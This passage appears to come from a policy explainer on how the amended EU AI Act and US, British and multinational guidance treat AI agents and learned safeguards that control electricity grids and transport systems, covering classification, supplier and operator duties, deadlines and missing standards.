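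The conventional gate has the same purpose but falls outside the Act because it isn't an AI system under the Act's definition. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules people have defined. A power-flow gate such as TwinGridShield applies equations and limits that engineers wrote.

The agent is harder to classify. Its purpose is to run the grid efficiently, and the amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. But another new paragraph includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That seems to cover an agent that can energise a line under repair.

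The company might reply that its gate would stop the dangerous command, so a failure of the agent would endanger nobody. But the gate would miss the danger if only a free-text maintenance note mentioned the crew. The company could also cite Recital 55, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. That description fits a safeguard better than an agent that does the switching. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the agent's status may remain uncertain until the Commission or a court settles it.

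The full set of duties could therefore apply to the learned safeguard but not to the agent it guards. This gives the company a reason to use a conventional gate instead. That choice is usually sensible when the hazard can be calculated, but leaving out a learned safeguard that would have read the maintenance notes could make the grid less safe.

The Act exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a person to assess. A program that highlights mentions of crews for control-room staff might qualify, but one that approves commands would not. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must document why the exemption applies and register the system. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement but reduced the information required.

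### Tools used solely for cybersecurity

Recital 55 also states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A program that scans network traffic for intruders would therefore not be high-risk under the infrastructure entry, and the same is true of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to utilities for finding software flaws. A learned gate that predicts whether a command will overload a line does not get this exemption, even if the company bought it mainly to protect against attackers.

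It is less clear whether a tool that responds to intrusions by itself is high-risk. An example is a tool that disconnects a substation's controller when it detects suspicious traffic from the substation. The recital would exclude this tool because its purpose is cybersecurity. However, a false alarm could leave staff unable to open a circuit breaker during a fault, so the new paragraph on dangerous failures would include it. Because that paragraph is binding and more recent, a cautious provider would treat the tool as high-risk.

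### Separate laws for trains, aircraft and cars

AI safety components in trains, aircraft and road vehicles can also be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to them directly. Section B of Annex I lists the EU laws on rail interoperability, civil aviation and vehicle approval, among others. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

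A learned obstacle detector like safe.trAIn's would therefore need approval under railway law, whose standards do not yet cover how to assess it. EASA has begun working out how to assess learned systems in aviation. The 2026 amendment also corrected the aviation regulation so that more of the rules made under that regulation must reflect the Act.

Another change lets member states allow tests of these systems in real conditions. A state must first adopt detailed requirements for the tests and notify the Commission. The tests must also comply with the sector's own law, so a railway would still need the usual permission to run a train.

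Annex III lists road traffic but not rail or air traffic. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European intelligent transport partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a system affected from December 2027. AI that controls traffic lights would probably come under the road traffic entry, because its failure could cause a collision. ADA-PMB, which recommends how German dispatchers should resolve conflicts between trains, does not come under this entry because it deals with rail traffic.

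Cable cars are among the few kinds of transport the Act applies to directly as a product law, because the law on cableways is in Section A of Annex I. Machinery was also in Section A until the European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B because the Act and the machinery regulation might overlap. They also required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation. Those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

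### Duties of the supplier

The main duties for high-risk systems would affect the supplier of a learned grid safeguard as follows:

| Duty | Application to the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable hazards, such as an overlooked crew, and test against thresholds set in advance |
| Data | Use training and test data that represent the grid and its maintenance notes |
| Logging | Make the safeguard record events automatically |
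| Human oversight | Design it so that staff can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State its accuracy in the instructions, and protect it against errors and attacks |
| Conformity assessment | Check that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a supplier could state an accuracy figure that is a poor measure of safety. If 1 command in 1,000 is unsafe, a safeguard that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every unsafe command. The electricity company should ask separately for the share of unsafe commands the safeguard approves and the share of safe commands it refuses.

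For human oversight, the Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the AI system to a halt in a safe state. When that system is a safeguard for another AI agent, stopping it should block all the agent's commands and leave the switching to staff. If stopping it let every command through, the grid would lose its protection just when staff had become suspicious.

For critical infrastructure on the Annex III list, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. This is much less demanding than railway approval, in which an independent assessor examines the safety case. The supplier could measure the miss rate on tests that use the same line ratings as the safeguard, as Rafy did with TwinGridShield, and people outside the company might not notice until the safeguard was in use. Authorities can check the documents later, and fines for breaching these duties can reach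 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

A high-risk AI system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under the conditions that act sets, also counts as meeting those of the AI Act. This saves suppliers of substation software from having to prove the same protections twice.

### Duties of the grid operator

The electricity company is a "deployer", meaning it uses the system under its own authority. It has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff, monitor the safeguard and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An outdated line rating or a wrong phase in the grid records could therefore cause legal problems for the company as well as unsafe approvals.

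A company that develops a safeguard for its own use is both provider and deployer. It can also become both if it buys a general-purpose AI system and turns it into a safeguard, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The company would then be responsible for a system it could not properly examine, so before it starts building, it should check whether the provider has set this restriction.

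The supplier must report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if the incident is a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a blackout that ends after six hours is irreversible, though a death or serious injury would count as a serious incident on its own. The supplier would not have to report a near-miss, such as an unsafe command that the learned safeguard approved and the conventional gate then blocked, even though other utilities using the same safeguard would want to know about it.

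The Act also limits suppliers' tests of an unfinished high-risk system in real conditions to six months, with a possible six-month extension. If a shadow trial counts as such a test, the electricity company could not run its agent for the 600 days needed to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 proposals are dangerous. It would need more evidence from elsewhere.

### The new dates and the missing standards

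High-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list, including systems for electricity and road traffic, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. The 2028 date matters less for trains and aircraft, because most of the duties apply to them only through their sector laws.

Sources disagree on when the new paragraphs on safety components take effect. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028. If the later date is right, a grid optimisation tool could not rely on the new exclusion for the first eight months that the duties apply, though the amended definition of a safety component would probably lead to the same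 result.

A supplier that has lawfully put at least one unit of a safeguard into service before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Parliament and Council do not explain whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. A supplier might therefore keep an outdated model in service because replacing it would trigger a full conformity assessment.

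Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without one, the electricity company's supplier has to decide what tests and records are good enough, and the authorities might disagree. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law, but sets no date for finishing them.

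The Commission's guidance is also late. Guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, and the amendment adopted that July still described guidance as delayed. The Commission now has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for products in Annex I. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the duties for grid safeguards begin, so a supplier that needs a year for tests will have to start without this guidance.

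### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most relevant government guidance for control rooms outside the EU is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

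1. Understand AI. Staff should know its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider its use in operational technology. The operator should have a good reason for using AI, protect its data and decide what it needs from vendors.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Somebody should be responsible for the AI, and the operator should keep testing it.
4. Embed safety and security. People should be able to oversee the AI, and plans for incidents should include its failures.

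The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions in operational technology. The electricity company could still let a language model add refusals to those of its conventional gate. Tagging the line for that gate would also be consistent with the advice, but making the language model the only check on maintenance notes would not.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that models of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. This bypassing can happen even without an attack. For example, staff who are tired of false refusals might give the agent a direct connection to the equipment for one urgent job and forget to remove it.

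The principles cover a wide range of equipment and do not set a maximum miss rate or a test that an AI safeguard must pass. They are probably most useful to a utility that has not yet worked out who is responsible for an AI system or how to run the grid without it.

### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun but not finished more specific guidance for infrastructure operators. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note released in April, announced a profile that would apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell developers what they require.

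Several of the note's examples resemble designs that engineers already use. Robots and vehicles would have redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", similar to the backup in a Simplex aircraft. Plant monitors would watch for conditions outside those in which engineers had verified them. AI agents that respond to cyberattacks would have tested guardrails, which matter because such a tool could disconnect a substation by mistake.

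The planned profile would also address the need for deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Determinism makes errors easier to reproduce and investigate but does not make them rarer. For example, a neural network that fails to recognise a person lying on a railway track in an image can make the same error every time it processes that image.

Sheh and Stanley ask operators, suppliers and researchers for examples, problems and existing policies that the profile should cover. The note does not yet contain requirements that an operator could apply. The framework it builds on is also changing, as NIST has announced a revision of the first version on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's separate *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, covers cybersecurity and AI more generally.

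### Ofgem's guidance in Britain

Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, with the aim of making AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It adds no new legal duties, but energy companies must still meet their licence conditions and existing laws when they use AI.

Ofgem expects companies to take more care where the risks are greater. A company would need much stronger evidence for a safeguard that can release switching commands than for a chatbot that answers questions about bills. This flexibility suits a field without settled test methods, but two companies could reach different conclusions about how much evidence is enough. Ofgem's later proposals on AI assurance could narrow that difference, though they too are for good-practice guidance, not binding rules.

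### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues argue that federal and state governments, as well as companies, should act early on AI in the grid. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to repeat this pattern with more at stake. Once AI is built into a grid's daily operation, removing it or correcting its design could be too expensive, so they want their proposed remedies in place while investment in AI can still cover the extra cost.

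The paper also notes that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Data centres need electricity, water and communications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. A blackout might cut the connection to an agent in a distant data centre that was meant to help restore power. An individual utility may not see how many others depend on the same data centre, which is a reason for a government to look at the whole system.

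There is also a financial argument for binding rules. If the law required a gate, an American utility could more easily convince its regulator that the expense was prudent. It also would not be at a disadvantage to a utility that had skipped the gate to save money.

Opponents argue that detailed rules go out of date and slow down useful AI. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that the US government should make this designation without using it as a "regulatory hammer". It recommends flexible limits on risk over rigid checklists, and more emphasis on fast recovery after an attack. For a grid, such a limit might be one unsafe command in 100 years. The company could choose how to meet the limit, but neither the company nor a regulator could easily verify that it had, because confirming such a low rate takes a very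 large amount of testing.

After a series of American outages between 11 and 17 November 2026, many people blamed AI. *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes some of them to routine malfunctions and others to a rush of patches for flaws that AI had found. It warns against hasty rules, because public suspicion pushes politicians towards heavy-handed regulation or bans. The causes were still under investigation, so this is weak evidence that AI was harmless. But the patches illustrate a problem for rule-makers, because a law that forced utilities to install every patch within days could itself cause outages.

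Some industry groups support government action. The OT Cyber Coalition, which represents operational technology security companies, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The recommendations include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI for defence. The coalition is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, so its proposals would do less to address dangerous mistakes that an AI agent makes on its own.

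Europe's experience partly supports both sides. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late standards and unprepared national authorities made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A binding requirement for accuracy is of limited use when nobody has agreed how to measure it. But the Act's deadline gives suppliers a reason to produce evidence they might never produce under a purely voluntary scheme.

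Without waiting for settled test methods, a government could require operators to keep independent records of every command an AI system sends to equipment and to report unsafe commands, including those a gate blocked. This would cost far less than a full conformity assessment, and the reports would provide the data on real errors that both a binding limit and a voluntary standard would need.
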